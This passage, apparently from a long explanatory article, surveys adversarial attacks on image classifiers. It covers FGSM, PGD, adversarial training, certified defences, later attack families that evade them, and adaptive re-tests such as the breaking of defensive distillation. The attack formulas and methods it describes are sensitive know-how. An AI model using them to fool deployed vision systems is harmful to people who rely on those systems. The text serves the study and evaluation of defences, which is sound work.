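# The discovery of new adversarial attack types in vision models, and why they are hard to enumerate

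## What an attack type is, and what a defence promises

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns an answer about it, such as a label, the outline of an organ, or the position of a pedestrian. Its developers train it by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers on a large set of labelled images are mostly right. An adversarial attack deliberately alters a trained model's input to make the model fail. Researchers have known since 2013 that very small alterations can be enough, and they have kept finding new ways to attack models, often after someone had published a defence against the old ones. If the number of ways were limited, a designer could list them and defend against the list. Whether it is limited depends on what counts as a separate way, and researchers use "new attack" to mean several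 different things.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label they had chosen. For one set of pictures they chose "ostrich", and AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, gave that label to every altered image, though the images looked unchanged to a person. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training data, which researchers call transfer. Battista Biggio and colleagues found the same weakness independently through security research in 2013, in older kinds of classifier as well as neural networks, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial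 that Biggio co-wrote.

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint, static-like pattern to the photograph, and the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon, although a person still sees the same panda. The pattern had a strength of 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale for pixel values, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

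An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. The condition that a person would still judge it correctly is very hard to define mathematically.

### The attacker's problem

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, an argument for defences that can adapt after deployment, write the attacker's aim in one line:

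P(x, y, M) = arg max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(M(x′), y)

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and M(x′) is the model M's answer on an altered image x′. The loss ℓ is a number measuring how wrong that answer is, which training reduces and the attacker tries to increase. The attack space T(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use. "Arg max" selects the version in that set with the largest loss, meaning the one on which the model does worst.

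An attack space has a type and a strength. Small pixel changes are an attack type, and a limit of 8 steps out of 255 on each pixel value sets the strength. Most of the literature works with Lp balls. An Lp ball is the set of all images within a fixed distance of the original, measured pixel by pixel. An L-infinity ball limits the largest single change, so the attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly. An L2 ball limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the whole change in one pixel. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an L2 radius of 1.0 permits a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 80 steps to each of ten pixels, 25 to each of a hundred, or 8 to each of a thousand. At commonly used radii, neither ball contains the other, and neither includes most of the images an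 attacker can make by warping the original, recolouring it or sticking a printed patch on it.

To include such alterations, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) replaces the ball with the set of all images that people would accept as deserving the same answer. This is the set defenders care about, but Dai and colleagues call the full space of possible alterations difficult to model mathematically. A ball is easier to use in a training algorithm or a proof, both of which need a set that can be computed with.

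A full description of an attack also includes what the attacker knows and wants. Together with T, these assumptions make up the threat model. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while one with black-box access can at most submit images and see the outputs. Some attackers want any wrong output, while others want a particular one.

### Searching the attack space

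Even a small ball contains far too many images to try one by one, and nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network. Attackers therefore use an attack procedure, an algorithm that searches for a good approximate solution.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, does this in a single step. The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the loss against the correct label. Backpropagation, the same calculation that drives training, then yields the gradient: for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. The attacker throws away the size of each entry, keeps its sign, multiplies by the permitted change ε and adds the result to the image:

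x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of ℓ(M(x), y) with respect to x)

Any value now outside the valid range, 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image, is clipped to the nearest limit. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes this clipping in the method.

The attack keeps only the sign of the gradient because the L-infinity ball limits each pixel value separately, so changing one value does not reduce how far the others can change. If the loss were linear near x, the attacker would raise it most by changing every value by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to work, and the same argument explains why such faint changes do so much damage. For a linear score with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels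 has about 150,000 values, so changing each by 0.007 shifts the score by roughly 1,000 times the average weight magnitude.

A single straight step is a crude way to search when the loss is curved. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner point out that the single-step method was designed for speed rather than the best result, and that several smaller steps do better within the same limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used the repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD starts from a random point in the ball around the image. In each round, it computes the gradient at the current point and takes a small signed step. If the step leaves the ball, PGD moves the image back to the nearest point inside. For an L-infinity ball, this means clipping each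 pixel value to within ε of the original.

To test how thoroughly PGD searches, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points for each of five test images from two standard datasets. The searches ended in many different places, but the losses they reached were close together, with no outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist.

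### Adversarial training and certified defences

Adversarial training runs an attack procedure during training and teaches the model to answer correctly on the examples it produces. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, giving equal weight to clean images and one-step adversarial versions. For this kind of network, the error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that when ε is large, a network trained on one-step examples can learn to handle only the narrow set of images that the one-step method produces, and show no robustness to PGD in the same ball.

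They therefore put the aim of training in a general form, usually called the min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(M(x′), y) ]

The symbol θ stands for the parameters of M. The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem from before. The developer's problem is the outer one, which is to choose θ so that the average worst-case loss is small. In practice, the developer runs PGD on a batch of training images against the current model, uses the altered images to update θ, and repeats with the updated model.

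Mądry and colleagues describe a small value of this quantity as a guarantee, which it would be, because the maximum covers every image in T(x). But PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Brau and colleagues explain that developers who train this way are minimising a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and can measure the resulting robustness only by trying known attacks on a test set. The measured robustness can depend heavily on which attack is used. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8 steps out of 255. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method,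 50.0% against seven rounds of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The network and the limit were the same in all three tests, so each figure is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

A certified defence replaces the search with a proof. For a given image, it guarantees that no input in a stated set changes the model's answer. In randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, the defender adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times over, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. If the classifier gives the winning label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the smoothed answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

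R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.5, a label that wins 99% of the time against a single rival gets a radius of about 1.16. The defender has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate itself holds with high probability, not with certainty.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this argument covers exactly the L2 ball. For any alteration larger than R, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its smoothed answer. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, their models were correct with a certificate on 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. Progress since then looks modest. At radius 2.0, Cohen and colleagues' models reached 19%, and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions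 with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) gives 24.8% for a newer design, by its developers' own measurement. A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, so a model can hold a valid certificate for a wrong answer, as Brau and colleagues note.

Developers can use proofs and attacks together to bound a model's true robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports, for its models, the share of images with a proof and the share that survive AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attack procedures. For the same model and ball, true robust accuracy is at least the first share and at most the second.

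### Four things people call a new attack

Sometimes a "new attack" is a new attack space, meaning a set of alterations that existing defences did not cover. Allowing larger alterations of a familiar type is a small instance of this. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The network held up well against attacks up to that limit, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond it.

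Other papers introduce a better way to search an existing space. PGD, for example, took over from the fast gradient sign method, but it searches the same norm ball, so the adversarial examples it finds were already in that space.

An attack can also be new because it works with a different level of access, typically less than before. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy when the attacker ran seven rounds of PGD on the network itself. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker ran them on a separately trained copy and transferred the results, and 86.0%, close to its clean accuracy, when the copy had had only ordinary training. Doing the same damage with less knowledge makes an attack more practical but adds nothing to T(x). Attacks with less access can still expose a bad test. The survey *Adversarial Examples* cites a finding that models trained on one-step examples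 resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones, even though a white-box attacker knows more. It attributes this to gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient a poor guide for the attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

Other attacks target a new kind of system. Akhtar and colleagues list attacks on models that outline the objects in a scene, detect them, or track them through a video. The permitted pixel changes may be the same as for a classifier, but failure means something different, such as a detector's box shifting or vanishing, so the attacker maximises a different loss. If a system takes other inputs besides images, the attacker can alter those too.

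New spaces and new kinds of system most directly affect whether anyone can enumerate the possible attacks, because each one adds to the list. A better search procedure doesn't add to the list, but it helps answer the more basic question of whether a defence works even within the space its designers chose.

### The defender's promise

Dai and colleagues describe the usual research problem as a game between a defender and an attacker, who both know the attack space T from the start. The defender chooses a defence algorithm and may tailor it to T. The attacker, who may know that algorithm, chooses a procedure for searching T. The defender then trains and deploys the model, and the attacker alters each test image while staying inside T. The defender wins if, with high probability, the error rates on altered and clean images both stay below limits acceptable for the task. The limit on clean errors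 rules out a model that resists every attack by giving all images the same label, as some of the smaller networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD ended up doing.

Under these rules the attacker can choose any procedure but cannot change the space, so a win for the defender applies only to T. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, likewise lists defended models by ball and radius, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 of them for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and 20 at an L2 radius of 0.5. A model's rank on either list reflects its robustness to one type of change at one strength. Dai and colleagues object that a real attacker need not stay inside T, and that the game gives the defender no way to respond after deployment, when somebody finds a space that the defence never covered.

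## Attack families published after the defences they bypass

Mądry and colleagues published adversarial training with PGD in June 2017. They assumed that attacks stay within an L-infinity ball, and most defences of the next few years also assumed some Lp ball. From December 2017, researchers published a series of attacks that change images in ways that fall outside any small Lp ball. Several of them tested their attack on models already defended against changes within such a ball, and measured how much accuracy dropped.

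### Moving the content of an image

A person hardly notices when a photograph shifts by a pixel or two, but the change in pixel values can be very large because each position now holds a nearby pixel's value. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) built an attack using only rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image in each direction, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Three numbers describe each change (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), so an attacker can cover the space with a grid. They tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image.

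A CIFAR-10 network with L-infinity adversarial training, similar to the one Aleksander Mądry and colleagues had studied, had a clean accuracy of 80.2%, which fell to 6.0% under the worst of the 775 combinations for each image. An ordinary network fell from 92.6% to 2.8%, so the adversarial training gave very little protection. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one, falling from 98.7% to 1.2% while the ordinary network fell from 99.3% to 26.0%. Rotating an image can cut off its corners, so the researchers repeated the test on ordinary networks with images padded by a black border, and the CIFAR-10 network still fell to 6.6%. Mądry co-authored both the attack and the defence.

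The usual gradient search for adversarial examples worked badly here. Two hundred rounds of PGD on the three parameters left the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 33.2% accuracy, an estimate more than five times too high. Picking the worst of ten random combinations left it with 19.4%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. Inside the L-infinity ball, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that searches from different starting points reached similar losses.

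Designers can avoid much of the damage once they know about the attack family. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, then classified each test image by majority vote over several randomly transformed copies. Accuracy under the grid attack rose from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet.

A month later came an attack that lets every pixel move separately. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, called it StAdv. The attacker chooses a flow field, which gives each pixel of the new image a small displacement pointing to the place in the original where it gets its value. If that place lies between pixels, the attack blends the four nearest ones, giving closer pixels more weight. The blending is smooth, so the attacker can compute how the model's output changes with each displacement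 and search for the flow field f that minimises

L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f)

The first term shrinks as the model comes closer to giving the wrong label the attacker wants. The second adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, and τ weights this sum. Penalising those differences makes neighbouring pixels move together, so the image bends gently and shows no visible noise. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers pairs of original and warped ImageNet-style photographs for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. They chose the warped image 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

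Xiao and colleagues tested the warped images on networks with three kinds of L-infinity adversarial training. On a large CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, StAdv succeeded 31.6% of the time, compared with 14.9% for the fast gradient sign method and 13.9% for an attack by Carlini and Wagner. On one MNIST network the figures were 48.4%, 4.4% and 3.0%. StAdv had succeeded more than 98% of the time on undefended networks, so the training stopped roughly half or more of the warped images in these tests. StAdv was more effective in a later test by Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), reported in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. It cut the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network trained at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 from 84.8% to 16.0%, while the pixel attack that the network had trained against cut it to 30.6%.

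Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, kept the idea of a ball but changed how to measure distance. They treat the brightness in an image as a quantity of material, scaled so that it adds up to 1, and ask how much work it takes to rearrange one image into another. A transport plan Π lists how much material moves from each pixel i to each pixel j, and C_ij is the cost of that move, here the distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

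d(x, x′) = min over Π of Σ Π_ij · C_ij, where Π takes exactly x apart and puts exactly x′ together

A radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel. Shifting a small bright shape sideways by one pixel is a small change by this measure, though it changes some pixel values completely. Turning the whole picture slightly greyer changes each pixel only a little, but the transport distance is large because brightness has to move across the image.

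At that radius, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 3%. A smaller network with a certified defence against L-infinity changes of up to 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61%, although it had not been trained for this attack. The 61% may overstate its robustness, though. Wong and colleagues used a fast approximation to bring the image back into the ball after each PGD step. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that the approximation produced images much closer to the original than the limit allowed, which made the attack "substantially suboptimal". *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) revised the same algorithm to make it more efficient.

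Wong and colleagues also trained a network on Wasserstein examples, and it kept 76% accuracy under their attack, with a clean accuracy of 80.7%. The certified defences they considered calculate how far each pixel value can vary and track those ranges through the network. In a Wasserstein ball, emptying a single pixel into its neighbours or filling it from them uses very little of the allowed distance. Each pixel can therefore take almost any value, and the ranges become too wide to prove anything. Researchers who could already certify an L-infinity ball would need a different kind of proof for a Wasserstein ball.

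### Recolouring, alone and in combination

Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, applies one function f to the colours of the whole image, so that all pixels of a given colour change to the same new colour. An L-infinity attacker alters each pixel independently, and the result soon looks like noise unless the changes are tiny. ReColorAdv keeps edges and shading intact, so it can shift colours further before anyone notices. The attacker sets the value of f on a grid of points in colour space and interpolates between them. The attack limits how far any colour can move and penalises functions that send similar colours in different directions. Laidlaw and Feizi got the most natural results in CIELUV, a colour space in which distance roughly matches the difference people see.

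Recolouring alone cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 3.0%. A network with L-infinity training kept 50.6% accuracy under recolouring, compared with 30.6% under the pixel attack it had trained for. TRADES, another training method built around small pixel changes, did better, with 59.2% under recolouring and 53.6% under the pixel attack. Training against an Lp ball therefore protects a model from some changes outside the ball, and recolouring alone is a weak example of a bypass.

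Combining attacks had a far larger effect. When Laidlaw and Feizi let the attacker recolour the image, warp it with StAdv and add small pixel changes, optimising all three together, the TRADES network's accuracy was 5.7%. They also proved, for a simple case, that combining two attacks can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose the attacker may change any pixel by up to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, and may also lighten or darken the whole image by up to 10%. Take two pixels with values of 0.5 and 0.8. Darkening by 10% gives 0.45 and 0.72, and adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.48 and 0.72. Pixel changes alone could not produce this result, because the second pixel has moved by 0.08, which is over the limit. Darkening alone could not produce it either, because the two values have shrunk by different proportions.

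### Visible patches and images made from scratch

The attacks so far all try to keep the altered image looking untouched. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave that up. Their attacker covers part of the picture with a small, conspicuous image and may change the covered pixels as much as he likes. To design the patch p, they solved

p̂ = arg max over p of the average of log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))

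Here A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch p pasted at location l after a rotation or rescaling t, and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. The average is taken over random images, locations and transformations, so the finished patch has to work on scenes the attacker has never seen. In the researchers' demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, was far less effective than the patches.

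Brown and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who meets a model built to resist small changes may switch to large ones. They did not test their patch on such a model, so they offered a clear argument but no measurement of how much the patch weakens a defence. Nine months later, *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested its own training method on patches and reported no other known method designed to resist them. By 2021 there was a certified defence, *PatchCleanser*.

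*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman, Shu and colleagues, May 2018) removed another assumption, that an attack starts from an existing image. Song and colleagues trained a generative model, a network that turns a random code and a chosen class into a new picture, then searched the codes for pictures that the model rated as likely for the class but the target classifier got wrong. Human judges confirmed that the pictures showed the chosen class. Using handwritten digits, house numbers and celebrity faces, the attack bypassed both strong adversarial training and certified defences. Because there is no original image x, the attack space T(x) has no centre, and a defender cannot cover these pictures by choosing a larger radius.

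The generative models of that time could not produce convincing pictures of everything in ImageNet. More recent attacks use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from it in many steps. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) tests attacks of this kind on twelve defended models and concludes that existing defences "remain ineffective", since they mainly address Lp changes. This is strongly worded, given that one of the older attacks used for comparison has an average success rate of 31.1% over the twelve models, against an error rate of 6.9% on clean images, so the models still classified most of the images correctly. However, the images came from an attack on a different network, and an attacker with full access would probably do better. *IDATA* (August 2026) presents another diffusion-based attack, meant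 to transfer between models.

### Large certificates for wrong labels

Certified defences are appealing because a more thorough search for attacks cannot break a correct proof. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) targeted the way people might use the certificate. A user could easily take a large certified radius as a sign that the image is untampered and the label is correct. Ghiasi and colleagues set out to make natural-looking images that get a wrong label and still earn a large radius.

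Their Shadow Attack adds a change δ to the original image x. For a chosen wrong label ȳ, it searches for the δ that maximises

−L(x + δ, ȳ) − λ_c · C(δ) − λ_tv · TV(δ) − λ_s · Dissim(δ)

L is the loss measured against the wrong label, so the first term pushes the classifier towards ȳ. The other terms are penalties weighted by the λs. TV (total variation) measures how much δ differs between neighbouring pixels, and keeping it low makes the change smooth. Adding the same amount of red to every pixel has zero total variation, so C limits the average change in each colour channel. Dissim measures how far the changes to red, green and blue differ from one another. When it is low, δ mostly lightens or darkens parts of the picture, like a soft shadow, rather than changing the colour balance. None of the terms caps the largest change to a pixel or requires δ to stay inside an Lp ball.

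An attacker who wants a certificate as well as a wrong label has to adapt the loss L to the defence. Randomized smoothing gives a larger radius when more of an image's noisy copies agree on the label. An ordinary adversarial example tends to sit just across the boundary between two labels, so noise pushes many copies back and the radius is small. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image and took 300 gradient steps to move the whole group to the wrong label. On CIFAR-10 they repeated this for every wrong label and kept the best result.

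The attack succeeded on every test image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. A stricter version, which changes red, green and blue by the same amount, succeeded on 98.5%. On CIFAR-10, the wrongly labelled attack images got larger certificates on average than unaltered images at all four noise levels tested. At a noise level of 0.50, the mean certified radius was 0.65 for attack images and 0.47 for unaltered ones. A smoothed classifier with additional adversarial training also gave attack images the larger mean radius, 0.65 compared with 0.60 for unaltered images.

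The ImageNet results are weaker than the paper's text suggests. Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attack radii are larger on average, but their figures show this only at the lowest of three noise strengths (0.31 against 0.30). At the other two, natural images had larger radii than the attacks (0.61 against 0.38 and 1.04 against 0.64). To save computation, the researchers tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels for each ImageNet image, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a user who saw a radius of 0.38 would have no obvious reason to distrust it.

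These certificates are all mathematically valid, but they guarantee only that the classifier's label stays the same within a given radius, not that the label is correct. Suppose the classifier labels the original x correctly with radius R, and the attack image x′ wrongly with radius R′. Every image within R of x gets the right label, and every image within R′ of x′ gets the wrong one, so the two balls cannot overlap and x and x′ must be at least R + R′ apart. With the mean CIFAR-10 radii above, that is an L2 distance of 1.12. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, it comes to about 5 steps out of 255 for each value, less than the 8 steps that L-infinity attacks on this dataset commonly use. An attacker can thus leave the certified region around x without making a large change to any one pixel.

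The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP, a certified defence against L-infinity changes. CROWN-IBP calculates the range of values each unit in the network can take when every pixel varies within a set limit, and issues a certificate if no other label could win. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked it using the loss term that its developers had used in training to encourage certificates. With a limit of 8/255, the larger CIFAR-10 models gave a correct, certified label to about 29% of natural images and a wrong, certified label to about 33% of attack images. With a limit of 2/255, the figures in the paper's table were 46% and 50%, but its text gives the second as roughly 15%.

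### How much the record proves

| First published | Family | What it changes | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Rotation and translation | Angle and position of the whole image | Similar images match pixel by pixel |
| December 2017 | Universal patch | Every pixel in one small region | The attacker wants to go unnoticed |
| January 2018 | Smooth warping (StAdv) | Position of each pixel's content | Attacks change values, not positions |
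| May 2018 | Generated images | The whole picture | An attack starts from a real image |
| February 2019 | Wasserstein-bounded changes | Brightness moves to nearby pixels | Distance means change in pixel values |
| June 2019 | Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | All pixels of a colour together | Only tiny changes escape notice |
| March 2020 | Shadow Attack | Broad, smooth light and dark areas | A large certificate means a safe label |

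The table gives the dates of the papers described above, which make the history look more orderly than it was. Engstrom and colleagues credit Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard with showing in 2015 that small rotations and shifts fool networks, two years before Mądry and colleagues trained against the L-infinity ball. Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 attack that used printed glasses to alter a fixed region of a face. TRADES came out a year after StAdv. Cohen and colleagues published their certificate in the same month as the Wasserstein attack, and J. Zico Kolter co-wrote both papers. Laidlaw and Feizi cite a 2018 attack that changes an image's hue and saturation, so recolouring was known before both TRADES and Cohen and colleagues' certificate.

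In these cases the attack, or something close to it, was public before the defence. The designers chose a set of attacks that they could compute with, and this set left out known attacks. Some entries in the table are therefore evidence of how narrow defences are, not of how hard attacks are to foresee.

Many of the defences also worked as claimed against the attacks they were designed for. Cohen and colleagues' proof, for example, covers only changes within an L2 ball, so a rotated or recoloured image outside that ball does not contradict it. An attack "bypasses" such a defence in the sense that someone relying on the model would get a wrong answer, even though the defence's original claim still holds. This differs from cases where a defence failed against the kind of attack it was designed for because someone searched for those attacks more effectively.

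The measured drops in accuracy are hard to compare because each paper sets its own limits, and 30 degrees of rotation and 8 steps of pixel value have no common unit. Engstrom and colleagues reduced the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 6.0% accuracy by combining rotation and translation. Translation alone left it with 59.0% accuracy and rotation alone with 21.0%. People would notice many of the larger rotations, though they would still recognise the object. Xiao and colleagues asked human judges whether their images looked real, and Song and colleagues asked whether theirs showed the intended class. Ghiasi and colleagues relied instead on sample pictures and the penalties in their formula.

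Published attacks are also a biased sample. A researcher who invents a way of altering images and finds that existing defences stop it has a much weaker paper, and may never publish it, so the literature can't be used to estimate how often new attack families fail. Lp training or certification gave considerable protection in two published cases, the certified network under the Wasserstein attack and the L-infinity-trained network under recolouring, but both appeared in papers that also reported more dramatic results.

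Counting papers would also exaggerate the number of families. *SSTA* (2023) uses StAdv's flow field and its formula for blending the four nearest pixels, but only on the most eye-catching region of the image. *STBA* (2024) applies the flow field to the image's fine detail and estimates gradients from the model's outputs, so the attacker needs less access to the model. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) uses the flow field to displace colour. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) lists patches that look like QR codes and a patch that needs no training data. The latter did no better than the original patch when the attacker had full access to the model. *ColorFool* (2019) recolours each region of an image according to what it shows.

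Some entries in the table overlap. Shifting a whole image sideways displaces every pixel by the same amount, so StAdv's penalty on differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels is zero and the shift counts as a perfectly smooth warp. Wong and colleagues describe the Wasserstein ball as naturally covering scaling, rotation, translation and distortion. These three rows could reasonably be merged into one family of attacks that move image content around. Other apparent variants are more distinct than they look. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), the attacker turns a three-dimensional model of an object before rendering it, which can bring into view a side of the object that rotating a flat photograph cannot show. A turn of about 8 degrees can be enough to change the label.

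The main finding survives these deductions because it rests on tests of the same network against different attacks, not on a count of papers. The L-infinity training raised accuracy under PGD from almost nothing but did little against a grid of rotations and shifts. Training against the newer family does not solve the problem either. When Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network against StAdv, its accuracy was 26.2% under StAdv, 8.0% under recolouring and 0.5% under small pixel changes. A network trained on the combination of all three had 3.6% accuracy when the attacker used the same combination. These were small networks from 2019, and larger ones might do better, but in this experiment the designers knew all three attacks and still did not get a robust model.

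An attack family can also keep working long after researchers have described it. Nine years after Fawzi and Frossard's paper, Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved test images by a single pixel and found that current models' internal representations changed significantly for about 40% of them. Very large and varied training sets had not taught the models to ignore such shifts, although some developers had hoped they would. Shifman and Weiss also tested a defence aimed at these shifts, which carefully chooses which crop of the image to classify. It cut the share of images on which a one-pixel shift could fool the model to under 5%, and lowered accuracy by about 1%.

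## Published defences re-tested with attacks designed for them

Most of the attacks in the previous section used changes that the defence was not built to resist. Other researchers test a published defence under its designers' stated threat model, which covers the changes an attacker can make, how strong they can be and what the attacker knows, but look for a better way to search for adversarial examples. If they find many more than the designers did, the original claim was wrong and not just narrow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) kept to this rule because breaking the threat model is often easy and does not show whether the designers tested their defence properly. An attack procedure designed with knowledge of the particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

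### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, proposed by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Distillation first divides the logits by a number T, the temperature, and a high T makes the probabilities more even. The designers trained one network at a high temperature, recorded its probabilities for every training image, and trained a second network with the same architecture to reproduce them at the same temperature. They set T back to 1 when using the second network. On MNIST, the success rate of the attack they tried fell from 91% with a training temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

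In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner traced this apparent robustness to the change of temperature. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the division stops. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

A small example shows why large logits stop an attack. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a logit 5 higher than the wrong one, and some permitted change to the image would lower that gap by 6, to −1, so an adversarial example exists. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. The size of its gradient is the size of the gap's gradient multiplied by the wrong label's probability, which here is 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.0067. PGD can still use a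 gradient this small because it uses only the gradient's sign.

Multiplying both logits by 100 leaves every image's label the same. The same change to the image still flips the label, because it takes the gap from 500 to −100. But the wrong label's probability before the change is now 1/(1 + e⁵⁰⁰), about 10⁻²¹⁷, and a 32-bit floating-point number cannot hold a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores a gradient of zero for every pixel, and PGD has no direction to move in. This is the simplest form of gradient masking, in which the adversarial example is still there but the search can't find it.

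Carlini and Wagner's attack measures success on the logits themselves. For a wrong label t that the attacker wants, it uses

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

where Z(x′)_i is the logit for label i. The value is positive while some other label leads and falls as t catches up. The constant κ sets how large a lead the attacker wants for t. There is no exponential to flatten the gradient. The attack then minimises the size of the change plus c·f, and searches for a value of c that produces an adversarial example with as little change as possible.

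Carlini and Wagner found an adversarial example for every image they tested against distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, under each of three measures of distance. They counted an attack as successful however much it changed the image, so the size of the change is more informative than the 100% success rate. When the attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, distillation raised the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They call the benefit marginal. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, but a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by less than 3 steps out of 255.

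A much simpler fix, dividing the logits by T again before the softmax, was enough to restore the older attack of Szegedy and colleagues. It did not restore the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues took every defence accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical certificate. There were nine. Because they did not pick and choose, their result is closer to a failure rate than most of this literature offers. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They got past six of these completely and one partly. (One of the six was a method for telling adversarial images apart from others, and its designers said they had not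 meant it as a defence.)

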